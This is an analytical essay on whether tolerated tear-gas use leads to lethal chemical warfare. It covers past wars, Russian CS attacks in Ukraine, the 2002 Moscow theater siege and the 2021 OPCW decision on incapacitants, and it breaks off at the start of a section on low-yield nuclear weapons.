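*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an internal US government report, listed the uses of lethal chemicals in war known by then: by both sides in the First World War, by Italy in Ethiopia, by Japan in China and by Egypt in Yemen. Iraq later used them against Iran. Italy began using mustard gas within months of invading Ethiopia. The other wars better fit the pattern that threshold creep predicts, at least in the order of events.

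| War | Did irritants come first? | Did lethal gas follow? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Yes, from August 1914 | Chlorine in April 1915 | Deadlock at the front; Germany's large chemical industry |
| Japan in China | Yes, from 1937 | Mustard gas from 1939 | China could not reply in kind |
| Egypt in Yemen | Probably, in 1963 | Yes, by 1967 at the latest | An enemy without gas masks; little outside scrutiny |
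| United States in Vietnam | Yes, from the mid-1960s | No | |
| Iraq against Iran | By most accounts, in 1982 | Mustard gas in 1983, nerve agent in 1984 | Fear of defeat; a lethal program already under way |

French troops took police tear gas to the front in August 1914, and German forces fired irritants at the French that October and at the Russians in January 1915, all with little effect. On 22 April 1915 the German army released chlorine near Ypres. German officials defended the attack by saying that the French had used gas first, so the earlier use of tear gas did serve as an excuse, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, is on record as telling the chemist Emil Fischer in December 1914 that he was unhappy with gases whose effects wore off and wanted one that would put men out of action permanently. He turned to lethal gas because irritants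 had failed and he could not otherwise break the deadlock. There is little sign that his opponents' tolerance of tear gas influenced him.

Japan's war in China comes closest to creep by deliberate steps. Historians have recovered orders in which the army authorized tear gas in 1937, harsher irritants in 1938 and trials of mustard gas in 1939. The foreign response stayed weak throughout. But creep does not easily explain why Japanese forces made little use of gas against the Americans, who could have retaliated and publicly threatened in 1942 to do so. If familiarity with tear gas had weakened the army's inhibitions, it would probably have used lethal gas more widely. Calculation about who could retaliate explains both the use of gas in China and the restraint against the Americans.

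In Yemen the order of events is less certain. Egypt intervened in the civil war there in 1962, and the first reports of gas bombs came from a royalist village in June 1963. Some analysts concluded from fragments that the early bombs contained tear gas. The American report dates Egypt's use of lethal agents from 1962, which would mean no tear-gas phase came first. By 1967 the Red Cross had evidence of lethal attacks. Egypt was fighting guerrillas in mountain caves who had neither masks nor gas, and few outsiders could reach the places it bombed.

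Iraq apparently used tear gas in 1982 to break up an Iranian offensive near Basra, and it worked. Iraq then used mustard gas in 1983. In 1984 a United Nations team confirmed that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used in Iran, but the United Nations did not name Iraq as the user until 1986. The success with tear gas may well have encouraged Iraqi commanders to go further. But Iraq had been working on lethal agents before 1982, so its government wanted them whether or not tear gas worked. If Iraqi leaders learned from the world's silence, they learned mostly from its failure to punish their use of mustard gas.

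### Vietnam

South Vietnamese troops were using American-supplied tear gas by 1964, and the press found out in March 1965. Amid the uproar, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the United States was not embarking on gas warfare and expected troops to use the agents only in riots or similar situations. That September, a US marine battalion used tear gas to clear tunnels where fighters and civilians were hiding, and commanders soon had general permission to do the same. By the end of the decade, the American armed forces had bought several thousand tonnes of CS, a tear gas, for the war. They used it far beyond riot control, to deny ground to the enemy and to drive soldiers out of bunkers into artillery fire.

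Creep therefore occurred within the use of tear gas. Rusk's limit disappeared within months, through steps that officials could each defend as humane or at least as no great change. The next stage would have been lethal gas. The United States kept lethal chemical weapons on Okinawa, and the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* recorded plans to move them to Johnston Island in 1971, but American forces never used them in Vietnam. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* reports that the other side also used small quantities of tear gas, yet even this exchange did not lead either army beyond irritants.

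There are several possible explanations for why the United States did not use lethal gas in Vietnam. American presidents since Roosevelt had opposed its first use. Lethal gas would have killed many of the civilians whom the army claimed to be protecting, and the Soviet Union or China could have supplied North Vietnam with chemical weapons to retaliate. The uproar over tear gas in 1965 also showed how much worse the reaction to nerve gas would be. The official defense of tear gas may also have helped prevent the use of lethal gas, because officials who had insisted for years that CS was not really gas warfare could hardly use sarin without discrediting what they had said. If so, the exception for tear gas helped protect the rule against lethal gas, but the other explanations are strong enough that Vietnam cannot prove this.

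Objections to tear gas also persisted after its use in the war became routine, which is contrary to the idea of creep, in which repeated use wears down objections. The later years of the war brought the General Assembly's resolution, the Senate's revolt over the Geneva Protocol, Ford's order and eventually a treaty clause against the practice.

### What investigators found in Ukraine

Ukraine first accused Russia of using chemical weapons in September 2022, according to the University of Navarra. In May 2023, a Russian battalion commander claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. But in May 2024 the OPCW still considered the accusations from both sides insufficiently substantiated, the Kyiv Independent reported. Ukraine then asked for technical help with samples from the front.

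The first report, in November 2024, dealt with the grenade at Illinka. The second, which OPCW (2025) announced in February, covered three incidents in October 2024 at Illinka and the nearby village of Mariivka. The laboratories found CS or closely related compounds in all four grenades from those incidents. The third, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), dated 20 June, concerned a February 2025 incident in Mariivka, at an observation post that the investigators already knew from one of the October incidents. Border guards had shot at an approaching drone, which hit the ground near their dugout and caught fire a few seconds later. The men who put out the fire saw two grenades there, both of which contained CS or its chemical traces.

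None of these reports assigned blame, because nobody had asked the teams to. Arias told member states in November 2024 that his staff's task had been only to identify what was in the grenade. When Russia criticized the second report, the OPCW's staff replied that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from" (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). The fact that the reports did not assign blame is therefore not a finding that the evidence was weak.

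RUSI had listed several ways to pursue the matter, including a formal demand that Russia explain itself and an investigation by OPCW inspectors of the alleged use. It also pointed to a 2018 decision that lets a state request experts to help identify those responsible for an attack on its own territory. Ukraine ran its own investigation with OPCW assistance. That November, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reported its finding that Russian forces had dropped the Illinka grenade from a drone. The evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The investigation was the first to connect the gas to the Russian military.

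This is still a finding by Ukraine, one of the belligerents. The OPCW reviewed how Ukraine collected and preserved its evidence and found the procedures consistent with OPCW standards. However, Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) notes that the OPCW has not issued an independent finding of responsibility for the full range of reported incidents. It also reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect. They accuse him of ordering attacks with at least seven gas grenades in the area between September 2024 and January 2025, but no court has tried the case.

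### Counting the attacks

The three OPCW reports cover five incidents. Ukraine's own count runs to thousands.

| Date of count | Recorded cases | Service members who sought care |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 626 | |
| February 2025 | 6,129 | |
| June 2025 | 9,905 | 2,591 |
| September 2025 | 10,978 | 2,862 |
| March 2026 | over 12,500 | |
| November 2026 | 14,189 | 3,664 |

The first figure, from the army's general staff, appears in Euromaidan Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog finds prohibited CS tear gas use against Ukraine forces* (2024), and the second in Shumilin's *Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirms Russia's use of chemical weapons* (2025). The next three come from Ukrainian diplomats' statements to the OPCW's Executive Council. The most recent is from UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). Most counts start in February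 2023, but the first goes back to 2022.

The early growth in recorded attacks is partly due to better record-keeping. Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW acknowledged in a presentation to the Council that the authorities had not documented attacks systematically until 2023. In its mid-2025 statement, *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use*, it said that most recorded cases involved munitions of unspecified types. By then, prosecutors had received information on more than 6,000 possible attacks and verified 72. A low number of verified cases is to be expected at an active front, where few soldiers can stop to collect soil samples, but it means that the totals consist mostly of unconfirmed allegations.

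Even so, Russia's use of tear gas became routine. Ukraine attributes the increase to Russia's lack of quick success and to a new type of gas grenade that reached Russian troops at the end of 2023. Dutch and German intelligence agencies concluded in mid-2025 that the practice had become "standardized and commonplace", as quoted by the University of Navarra.

Recorded use appears to have slowed after May 2026. Ukraine recorded 6,540 cases in 2025, or about 545 a month, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Россию уличили в применении слезоточивого газа против украинских военных* (2026). The total had passed 13,300 by May 2026, according to online.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has named the number of chemical munitions*. It then rose by fewer than 900 over roughly the next six months, or under 150 a month. Officials had described use in the first half of the year as consistently high, so either attacks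 or reports of them became rarer afterwards.

There is also little sign that the average attack became more harmful. About 26 service members had sought care for every hundred recorded cases in June 2025, September 2025 and November 2026. This measure is crude because soldiers may not report mild symptoms and one attack can affect several people. Ukraine also says that some soldiers died from tear gas in enclosed shelters and from a poison it could not identify, but it does not say how many.

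### The chloropicrin allegation

If Russian forces have moved from tear gas to something more dangerous, the most likely agent is chloropicrin, which was used as a choking agent in the First World War. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using it along with riot-control agents. According to the Kyiv Independent, the department thought Russian forces wanted to drive Ukrainians out of fortified positions. The Kremlin called the accusation baseless. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a riot-control agent excludes any chemical listed in its schedules. Chloropicrin is listed, so nobody could defend it as a kind of tear gas.

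Ukraine says its own laboratories found traces of chloropicrin in 2024, although the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW concedes that the chemical breaks down quickly outdoors and is hard to trace to its source. Laboratories working for the OPCW looked for scheduled chemicals as well as riot-control agents, and the OPCW's published findings from this work name only CS. This is weak evidence against the chloropicrin allegation, because all the samples came from two villages in one region and all the grenades were of one type.

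Even a confirmed case would not establish creep, because the order of events is unclear. The Americans accused Russia of using both chemicals at once, and according to Ukraine's presentation, Russia's methods have stayed much the same since the invasion began. Over a longer period, the order is the reverse of what we would expect from creep. The OPCW found that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020 with a Novichok-type nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia for using Novichok against the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. Russia denies both. If the accusations are true, its government was willing to use nerve agents years before its troops dropped tear gas into Ukrainian trenches.

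### Denials and penalties

Russia denies using riot-control agents as weapons. In TASS's *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev's chemical provocation against Russia* (2024), the Russian foreign ministry claimed that the OPCW broke custody rules when handling the evidence, and it accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself. The ministry said Russia had not asked the OPCW to verify those accusations because Ukrainian attacks would endanger the inspectors. Ukraine rejects the accusations and says its forces have no such grenades in service.

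Russian officials say that Russia complies with the treaty. They have not argued that tear gas in a trench is lawful, though they could have tried, using language about saving lives from American policy. Ukraine also reports that someone had deliberately erased most of the factory markings on a grenade it recovered, which suggests that the users expected consequences. The prohibition therefore still makes open defiance unattractive, although it did not prevent thousands of reported attacks.

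The United States imposed sanctions over chloropicrin and riot-control agents in 2024. Britain sanctioned two officials and an institution in July 2025. The European Union's separate chemical weapons list, which is not confined to Ukraine, covered 25 people and six companies in late 2025, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Attacks did not obviously fall after any of these penalties. UNN's *Occupiers drop grenades with dangerous chemicals from drones* gives its largest monthly total, 894 cases, for April 2025, almost a year after the American sanctions.

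Russia has lost support at the OPCW. In 2023 it received 65 votes and missed re-election to the 41-member Executive Council by one. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that it received 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026. The votes reflect the whole war, not just the use of riot-control agents, but they hardly suggest that other governments have grown used to Russia's conduct. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that, the day after the 2026 vote, officials from 34 countries and the EU demanded an end to the use of riot-control agents and called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. A similar statement in 2024 had the support of 59 states, but the two statements had different formats, so the drop may not mean anything.

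A shortage of money may limit what the OPCW can do next. The Russian tabloid Life.ru reported in *Исполнительный совет ОЗХО вновь сформировали без участия России* that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, planned to suspend some operations from 1 December 2026 because members owed about 20 million euros in dues. If the OPCW could not pay for investigations, violations would carry less risk for everyone, including governments that have never used tear gas in war.

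### What so few wars can show about cause

Historians know about these wars because someone used gas in them, which makes them a poor sample for judging whether tear gas leads to lethal gas. Anyone who looks for tear gas use before the famous gas attacks will often find it, if only because a government with a chemical weapons program usually has irritants too and tries the milder agents first. The program would then explain both, and the tear gas need not have caused the lethal attacks.

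A fairer test would take every war in which an army had tear gas available and compare how often the armies that used it and those that did not went on to use lethal gas. Nobody has a complete list of such wars. Police forces in most countries hold tear gas, and there have been well over a hundred wars since 1945, with documented large-scale use of lethal gas in only a few. Small uses of tear gas that were not followed by lethal gas are probably missing from the record, so the known cases make creep look more common than it is.

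Some of the best-known cases don't follow the expected order either. In Syria, the government's sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 came before most of its attacks with chlorine, which is less deadly. In the Second World War, the main European armies stocked both irritant and lethal gas but made little or no use of either on the battlefield, although European armies had used both in the First World War.

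With so few wars, the details of each matter more than the overall count. The German and Japanese records support a connection between irritants and lethal gas, but in both cases it arose mainly from the army's own experience. Commanders tried a weak gas, wanted a stronger one and thought they could get away with using it. Refusing to tolerate the weak gas might have interrupted that process by attaching consequences to the first step, but it would not have removed the deadlock in France or given China the means to retaliate. In Vietnam, experience with tear gas on a much larger scale did not lead commanders to demand a stronger gas.

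The evidence that would settle whether threshold creep occurred in Ukraine is probably in Russian files. An order in which officials justified chloropicrin on the grounds that tear gas had brought few consequences would strongly support threshold creep, while an order from early 2022 authorizing both agents would count against it.

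## Case history: the Moscow theater siege and the rule on incapacitants

Armies and police have often used tear gas, but only one large-scale use of an incapacitant is well documented. In October 2002, Russian security forces released one in a Moscow theater to end a hostage crisis. For the next nineteen years, governments disagreed about whether the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed this, and several took an interest in similar chemicals. In 2021, the convention's members decided that such use did not count as law enforcement.

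### The siege

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 Chechen separatists with machine guns and explosives seized the Dubrovka theater, where the musical *Nord-Ost* was playing. They took more than 800 people hostage, rigged the building with bombs and stationed 18 suicide bombers among the audience. They demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Over the next two days they let journalists and public figures in to talk and released several hostages, but reached no agreement.

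Before dawn on 26 October, the security forces released an aerosol into the auditorium. Once the attackers controlling the explosives had lost consciousness, a special squad stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers where they lay. No bomb went off, but 129 hostages died. Riches, Read and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties*, attributed 125 of the deaths to the aerosol combined with inadequate medical care. The attackers had shot a few of the others. Official totals differ slightly because Russian agencies counted the dead in different ways.

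The government would not tell doctors what the chemical was, and it did not answer foreign embassies that asked. Doctors had to work out from the patients' symptoms that they were probably treating poisoning by an opioid, a drug related to morphine. Four days after the assault, the health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said the aerosol was a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that hospitals use as an anesthetic. He called fentanyl a non-lethal medical preparation and said the troops had used no substance prohibited by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

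The treaty's schedules do not list fentanyl derivatives, but the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. Shevchenko's claim is correct only if ending the siege counted as law enforcement and the type and quantity of the chemical suited that purpose.

Riches and colleagues, who worked at the British government's defense laboratory at Porton Down, tried to identify the chemical independently. They had clothing and blood from two British survivors and urine that a third survivor gave five days after the assault. Their first tests of the clothing and blood found nothing, but a more sensitive method detected two drugs of the fentanyl family on one survivor's shirt. The urine contained a breakdown product that probably came from one of these drugs. Tests of the other survivor's clothes were inconclusive, and the blood tests found nothing. The team could not determine the proportions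 of the two drugs. Traces from two people are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the Russian government's later statement to a court that it had used fentanyl derivatives.

### The judgment in Strasbourg

In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), a case brought by 64 survivors and relatives of the dead, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg considered whether Russia had violated the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It did not rule on whether the gas was lawful under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

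The judges first had to decide whether the gas had killed anyone. Russia's official experts had attributed the deaths to illness and the strain of the siege, and found no "direct causal link" to the gas. The judges called it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died of pre-existing conditions in one place at almost the same time. None of the hostages had died of such causes during the three days of captivity. The judges concluded that the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths, but declined to decide whether it was lethal force or a non-lethal weapon.

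The judges nevertheless accepted the decision to use the gas, because the attackers' bombs could have killed everyone in the hall, the main demands were unrealistic, and the authorities had good reason to think an assault was the lesser evil. The applicants argued that the gas was an indiscriminate weapon, since it struck hostages and attackers alike. The judges disagreed, because the gas was not supposed to kill and left the hostages "a high chance of survival". They did not try to assess the dose. They noted that the gas had not worked instantly and that some hostages had stayed conscious and walked out, but they believed it had made an explosion less likely.

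The judges examined the rescue more strictly, because the authorities had had about two days to prepare and controlled the area outside the building. They found that the planners had expected wounds from bullets and explosions, and had therefore reinforced the hospitals mostly with surgeons, although the victims would need toxicologists. Nobody had warned most of the medics about the gas. The mass evacuation began more than an hour after the gas was released, and unconscious hostages went on breathing it in the meantime. Rescuers laid many of them on their backs, which put them at risk of choking. One bus carried 22 critically ill people with a single paramedic, and one hospital received 213 victims within half an hour, while the hospital nearest the theater admitted far fewer people than planned. About 60 of the dead had no trace of medical treatment when they reached a hospital.

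The court unanimously found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning and conducting the rescue poorly, and again by failing to investigate properly. The security service had never revealed the formula of the gas, even to the investigators, and officials had destroyed the working papers of the team that ran the operation. The court ordered Russia to pay about 1.25 million euros in all, according to *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M* (Odynova, 2011).

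Dividing the operation in this way left a gap in the judges' reasoning. They approved the gas partly because the hostages were likely to survive, and said that their survival depended on the rescue. But the people who chose the gas could also have prepared doctors for it, and had not. If the rescue made the gas acceptable, the likely quality of the rescue should have counted in deciding whether to use the gas at all. Another government could read the ruling as permission to use an incapacitant in a similar crisis, as long as it provides enough medical help.

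### Why "non-lethal" is disputed

An anesthetist gives one patient a measured dose, watches their breathing and can ventilate them if it stops. When an incapacitant fills a theater, nobody can control how much each person inhales, and everyone keeps inhaling it until someone carries them out.

Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis (2003), in *Beware the Siren's Song*, built a simple model of the problem within five months of the siege. It starts from the safety margin, the ratio between the exposure that would kill half of a group and the exposure that would disable half of it. A rescue force has to disable almost everyone in the building, because a single conscious bomber could kill them all. That takes much more of the chemical than it takes to disable the average person, and at that level some people die even if the margin is wide.

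Klotz and colleagues modeled a chemical whose lethal exposure is a thousand times its disabling exposure, a wider margin than that of any known anesthetic or sedative. They calculated that releasing enough to disable 99% of the people present would kill about 9% of them. The US military's standard for a non-lethal chemical was that it should disable 98% of its targets and kill fewer than 0.5%. In the model, even under ideal conditions, a chemical's lethal exposure would have to be nearly ten thousand times its disabling exposure to meet that standard.

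For Moscow, the paper gives 127 deaths among 750 hostages, or about 17%. The rate is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many people were in the theater. The 125 deaths linked to the aerosol come to just under 16% if there were 800 people, and a little under 14% if there were 900. The Russian government gave the Strasbourg court a death rate of 0.9%, but that counted only deaths in hospital, excluding people who had died in the theater or arrived beyond saving. On any reasonable count, the gas killed roughly one hostage in seven. Klotz and colleagues compared this with weapons considered lethal. Gas killed about 7% of its casualties in the First World War, and grenades typically kill about 10% of theirs.

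Moscow is an imperfect test of the model. The model leaves out medical care, and better care would have saved some of the dead. The gas also did not disable everyone. The 9% figure assumes that a drug's effects increase gradually with exposure. If they increase more steeply, the same safety margin produces many fewer deaths. Klotz and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that other simplifications made the model too optimistic, especially the assumption that everyone is equally sensitive. The exact percentage therefore deserves less weight than the reason behind it, the need to disable everyone at once.

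Even a deadly gas might have been worth using in Moscow, because an assault without it might have killed most of the hostages. Mark Wheelis, one of the model's three creators, accepts in his Issues in Science and Technology essay *“Nonlethal” Chemical Weapons* that police might use such chemicals as a last resort. He does so while expecting 10 to 20% of those exposed to die. But he also asks whether the tactic could work twice, since hostage-takers who have heard about Moscow could detonate their bombs at the first sign of gas.

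### The law-enforcement argument

The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts law enforcement "including" domestic riot control, and that word implies that law enforcement covers more than riots. The treaty also does not expressly limit police to riot-control agents, and such a limit would be hard to reconcile with some governments' use of lethal injection to execute prisoners. On this reading, a government could use a fentanyl derivative against hostage-takers as long as the type and quantity suited the task.

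The Wheelis essay treated law-enforcement use as legal and argued about whether it was wise. Opponents of that reading relied mainly on the condition about type and quantity, arguing that a chemical that kills one in seven of the people it is meant to rescue is unsuitable for a rescue. A practical worry was that an army could develop an incapacitant under a police label without other governments knowing, because states must declare riot-control agents but not other police chemicals. Volokh's point about costs would then apply, since the police would already have paid for the research.

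The United States had also been interested in incapacitating chemicals. It produced one as a standard weapon in the 1960s but, as Klotz and colleagues recount, later destroyed its stocks because the effects were too unpredictable. Around the time of the Iraq war, the Arms Control Association reported that many Pentagon officials saw an obvious appeal in chemicals that could disable a crowd in which fighters and civilians were mixed. But by 2013 the United States was officially saying that it did not develop, produce, stockpile or use incapacitating chemicals. That year, Germany and Switzerland declared that their national laws allowed only riot-control agents for law enforcement.

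Meanwhile, American suspicion of Iran was growing. The Trench's *Weaponisation of fentanyl* (2025) traces the change through the State Department's annual compliance reports. In 2015 the department questioned whether Iran had fully disclosed its research on "highly potent pharmaceutical compounds". By 2020 it was concerned that Iran was pursuing such agents "for offensive purposes". The department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) based its concern about Iran on Iranian scientific publications. It expressed similar concerns about Russia and said that scientists at a Chinese military institute had shown interest in military applications.

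### What the 2021 decision declares and omits

Support for a rule on incapacitants grew slowly at the OPCW. In 2015, 23 member states urged the others to state their positions on police use of these chemicals. By March 2021, 32 states were sponsoring a draft decision, and the Executive Council recommended it that month. OPCW (2021) listed 52 sponsors when the full membership adopted the decision on 1 December. The vote was 85 to 10. The treaty had 193 members, so about half abstained or did not vote.

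Under the decision's main sentence, only aerosol use is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A government that accepts this can no longer defend an operation like the one in Moscow as police work. The treaty's ban on specially designed munitions and devices also covers those that release such aerosols, according to the decision. This matters more for prevention than the sentence about use, because it lets other governments object to a weapon before anyone uses it.

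The decision does not list chemicals or precisely define the category. It covers aerosols but not other delivery methods, such as darts or injections, and it expressly leaves medical and other permitted uses unaffected. It does not require anyone to declare research or stocks, and it creates no new inspections. It does not mention Moscow, though it refers to the "permanent harm and death" that aerosolized use in law enforcement has caused.

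The drafters also wrote that their understanding rested on current scientific and technological progress, and they asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to keep the subject under review and report at least to every review conference. Tying the rule to the science is sensible if the objection to incapacitants is that they kill too many people. Unlike the battlefield ban on tear gas, though, the rule gives a government a way to reopen the question by claiming to have found a safer incapacitant.

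### The Russian and Iranian objections

Russia set out its objections in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). It said nobody could tell which chemicals the proposal covered, since almost anything that affects the body also involves the central nervous system. Without a list, it argued, states would apply the rule differently at home and could easily accuse one another of breaking it. It also feared that the rule would harm medicine and industry, which use vast numbers of such compounds.

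The concern about medicine is weak, because the decision restricts only law-enforcement use and so does not affect medical products such as asthma inhalers. The complaint about definitions is stronger, because a chemical could both irritate the eyes and affect the brain, and police forces need to know whether they may keep it. But a list of covered chemicals would encourage governments to look for compounds that were not on it.

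Russia's procedural objection was stronger. It said the decision would create a new obligation, which requires a formal amendment that each state can then ratify. The Islamic Republic of Iran (2021) made the same argument in a statement to the Executive Council and said the Council's action was beyond its powers. The sponsors could reply that the treaty lets its members decide any question related to it, and that they were only applying the existing condition about type and quantity. Under the general law of treaties, however, an agreed interpretation carries full weight when all the parties share it, and ten had voted no. The decision is good evidence that many governments read the treaty this way, but it is doubtful that it binds a state that rejected it.

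Iran also pointed out that the treaty mentions law enforcement and riot-control agents separately, so police are not limited to riot-control agents. It argued that the safety of these chemicals varies widely and claimed that one sedative was less toxic than CS. If so, a single rule for the whole category makes little sense. But Iran conceded that fentanyls might have a low safety margin. Fentanyls were used in the Moscow theater, and the United States suspected Iran of developing them, so the argument offers little support for using the drugs in dispute.

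Russia's argument about counter-terrorism was the hardest to answer. It said that only an inhaled chemical could stop a group of people quickly and reversibly. "Reversibly" is hard to accept after 125 deaths, but the Strasbourg judges had agreed that the gas reduced the risk of an explosion. A government that follows the decision gives up a method that might save more hostages than it kills in a future siege. The sponsors evidently thought this worthwhile to keep such weapons out of state arsenals, though the decision does not discuss the trade-off.

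To embarrass Western governments, Russia listed their past research on incapacitants and argued that it contradicted the treaty, because incapacitating chemicals are toxic chemicals that fall within the definition of chemical weapons. If that is right, it undermines Shevchenko's defense of Russia's own operation in Moscow. Russia's alternative plan was to define the terms, draw up a list of chemicals, remove 42 chemicals that states had wrongly declared as riot-control agents and then amend the treaty. This would have produced a clearer rule, but it would have taken years, and states that preferred no rule would have opposed any amendment.

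After the vote, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision would have no "political and practical" consequences. China, Iran, Russia and Syria declared jointly that the treaty lets members choose their own methods of law enforcement.

### Accusations since the decision

Israel, which has signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, accused Iran at the OPCW's annual conference in November 2024 of violating the treaty with a fentanyl program. Iran's representative, Kazem Gharibabadi, dismissed the concerns as "unsubstantiated" and "baseless", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iranian Pharmaceutical Based Agents and the OPCW*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, reported that an Israeli diplomat repeated the charge in July 2025 and said the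 work had gone on for two decades. FDD suggested that further military strikes on Iran's chemical weapons assets might be necessary.

A later brief from FDD (2026) reported suspicions that Iran used such agents against protesters in January 2026. If true, this would be the clearest violation of the 2021 decision so far. No international investigation has confirmed it, and it is hard to distinguish an incapacitant from heavy exposure to tear gas using symptoms reported from a chaotic street protest. Mehr News Agency's *Chemical arms are unjustifiable under any circumstances* reported that Gharibabadi restated Iran's complete opposition to chemical weapons at the OPCW conference in November 2026. His statement is compatible with Iran's 2021 position that the ban does not cover police use of these chemicals.

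The United States has also kept up its complaint about Chinese research, which appeared in the Biden administration's last compliance report, according to The Washington Times (2025). Accusations against Russia have mostly concerned chemicals other than incapacitants. The UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026) listed Novichok, riot-control agents in Ukraine, and a toxin that Britain thinks killed Alexei Navalny. A month earlier, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* had made the creep argument, warning that the norm would erode if such violations went unchallenged. Neither statement accused Russia of using an incapacitant again.

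### Nineteen years from the siege to the rule

The early reaction to the Moscow siege was what people who fear threshold creep would expect. Western leaders mostly blamed the hostage-takers for the deaths, and no government is publicly known to have used the treaty's procedures to challenge Russia. A powerful state had killed more than a hundred people with a chemical of doubtful legality and faced almost no consequences at the OPCW. Other governments could easily have concluded that incapacitants were now acceptable.

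Little threshold creep followed the siege. Police forces did not adopt the method, and no other government has acknowledged a comparable operation. Opposition grew, from 23 states that objected in 2015 to 85 that voted to tighten the rule in 2021. Crowley and Dando (2022), two longtime researchers on these weapons, wrote about the decision in *Science* under the title *Central nervous system weapons dealt a blow*.

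The ban deserves only part of the credit, because incapacitants had defects that made them easier to give up. They had disappointed the American military well before 2002, and the Moscow siege showed how many people they could kill. The State Department also described the decision as partly a response to Iranian and Russian programs, so the siege may have mattered less than later suspicions about them. Still, this is how a ban can come to cover a borderline case again. A permissive reading stays available for years, but few governments rely on it, and eventually enough of them reject it.

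If the accusations are correct, the Iranian program is the best candidate for an example of threshold creep. To trace it to Moscow, historians would need to find Iranian officials citing the siege as proof that such weapons work, or the mild reaction to it as proof that they carry no penalty. Scientific publications can show what researchers were studying but seldom why their government wanted it. Iran also had reasons unrelated to the siege, since Iraqi gas attacks in the 1980s had given it a long interest in chemical warfare.

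The decision's weakness is that the governments it most concerns rejected it. They argue that the chemical weapons ban, whose validity they do not dispute, never covered police use of these chemicals, and they can maintain that position indefinitely. The next review conference is due in 2028, and the Scientific Advisory Board must report to it on these chemicals. If a government plausibly claimed at the conference to have a much safer incapacitant, the members would have to decide whether they had objected to these chemicals only because of the death rate.

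## Case history: low-yield nuclear weapons, built but not used

Governments have built thousands of low-yield nuclear weapons since the 1950s and made detailed plans for using them, but no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945. Threshold creep is supposed to start when borderline use becomes routine, as it did with tear gas in Vietnam. That has never happened with nuclear weapons, so this case can test only the weaker claim that building small warheads and planning for their use gradually makes leaders more willing to use them.

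### Battlefield weapons and their withdrawal

The US Army fired a nuclear shell from a cannon in a 1953 test. Two years later, President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use such weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Many other types followed, including nuclear landmines, mines that frogmen would attach to ships' hulls, and short-range nuclear rockets (Wolfsthal, 2017, *Say No to New, Smaller Nuclear Weapons*). One of the smallest weapons, the Davy Crockett, had an explosive force of about 20 tons of TNT, and a few soldiers could fire it from a jeep. By the early 1970s, the United States kept about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Europe.

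American officials gradually lost confidence in the smallest of these weapons. Christopher Ford (2020), then the State Department's senior arms control official, wrote that studies and NATO war games in the late 1970s and early 1980s had found little deterrent value in nuclear weapons kept near the front. Enemy troops could overrun the weapons, and commanders could lose control of them. An officer about to lose his nuclear shells to an advancing tank column would have a strong reason to ask permission to fire them.

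The neutron bomb provoked the fiercest public dispute. It releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast than an ordinary nuclear weapon, so NATO could have used it to kill Soviet tank crews with less damage to nearby West German towns. When the American press reported on the program in 1977, opponents called it a weapon that killed people and spared property. President Carter postponed production in 1978. Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the warheads in the United States, which dismantled them after the Cold War. NATO had thousands of warheads in Europe that were more destructive, and few of them had caused such an outcry. The prospect of less damage evidently did not make the weapon more acceptable to many Europeans, partly because they feared that NATO would be more willing to use it.

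The American and Soviet governments reduced their reliance on tactical nuclear weapons after almost four decades of planning to use them. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush withdrew all American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from overseas and removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures the next month. In *The Return of Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, Prasad writes that the pledges led both governments to withdraw thousands of warheads, although neither accepted a legal obligation or let the other verify its withdrawals.

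### The American return to low yields

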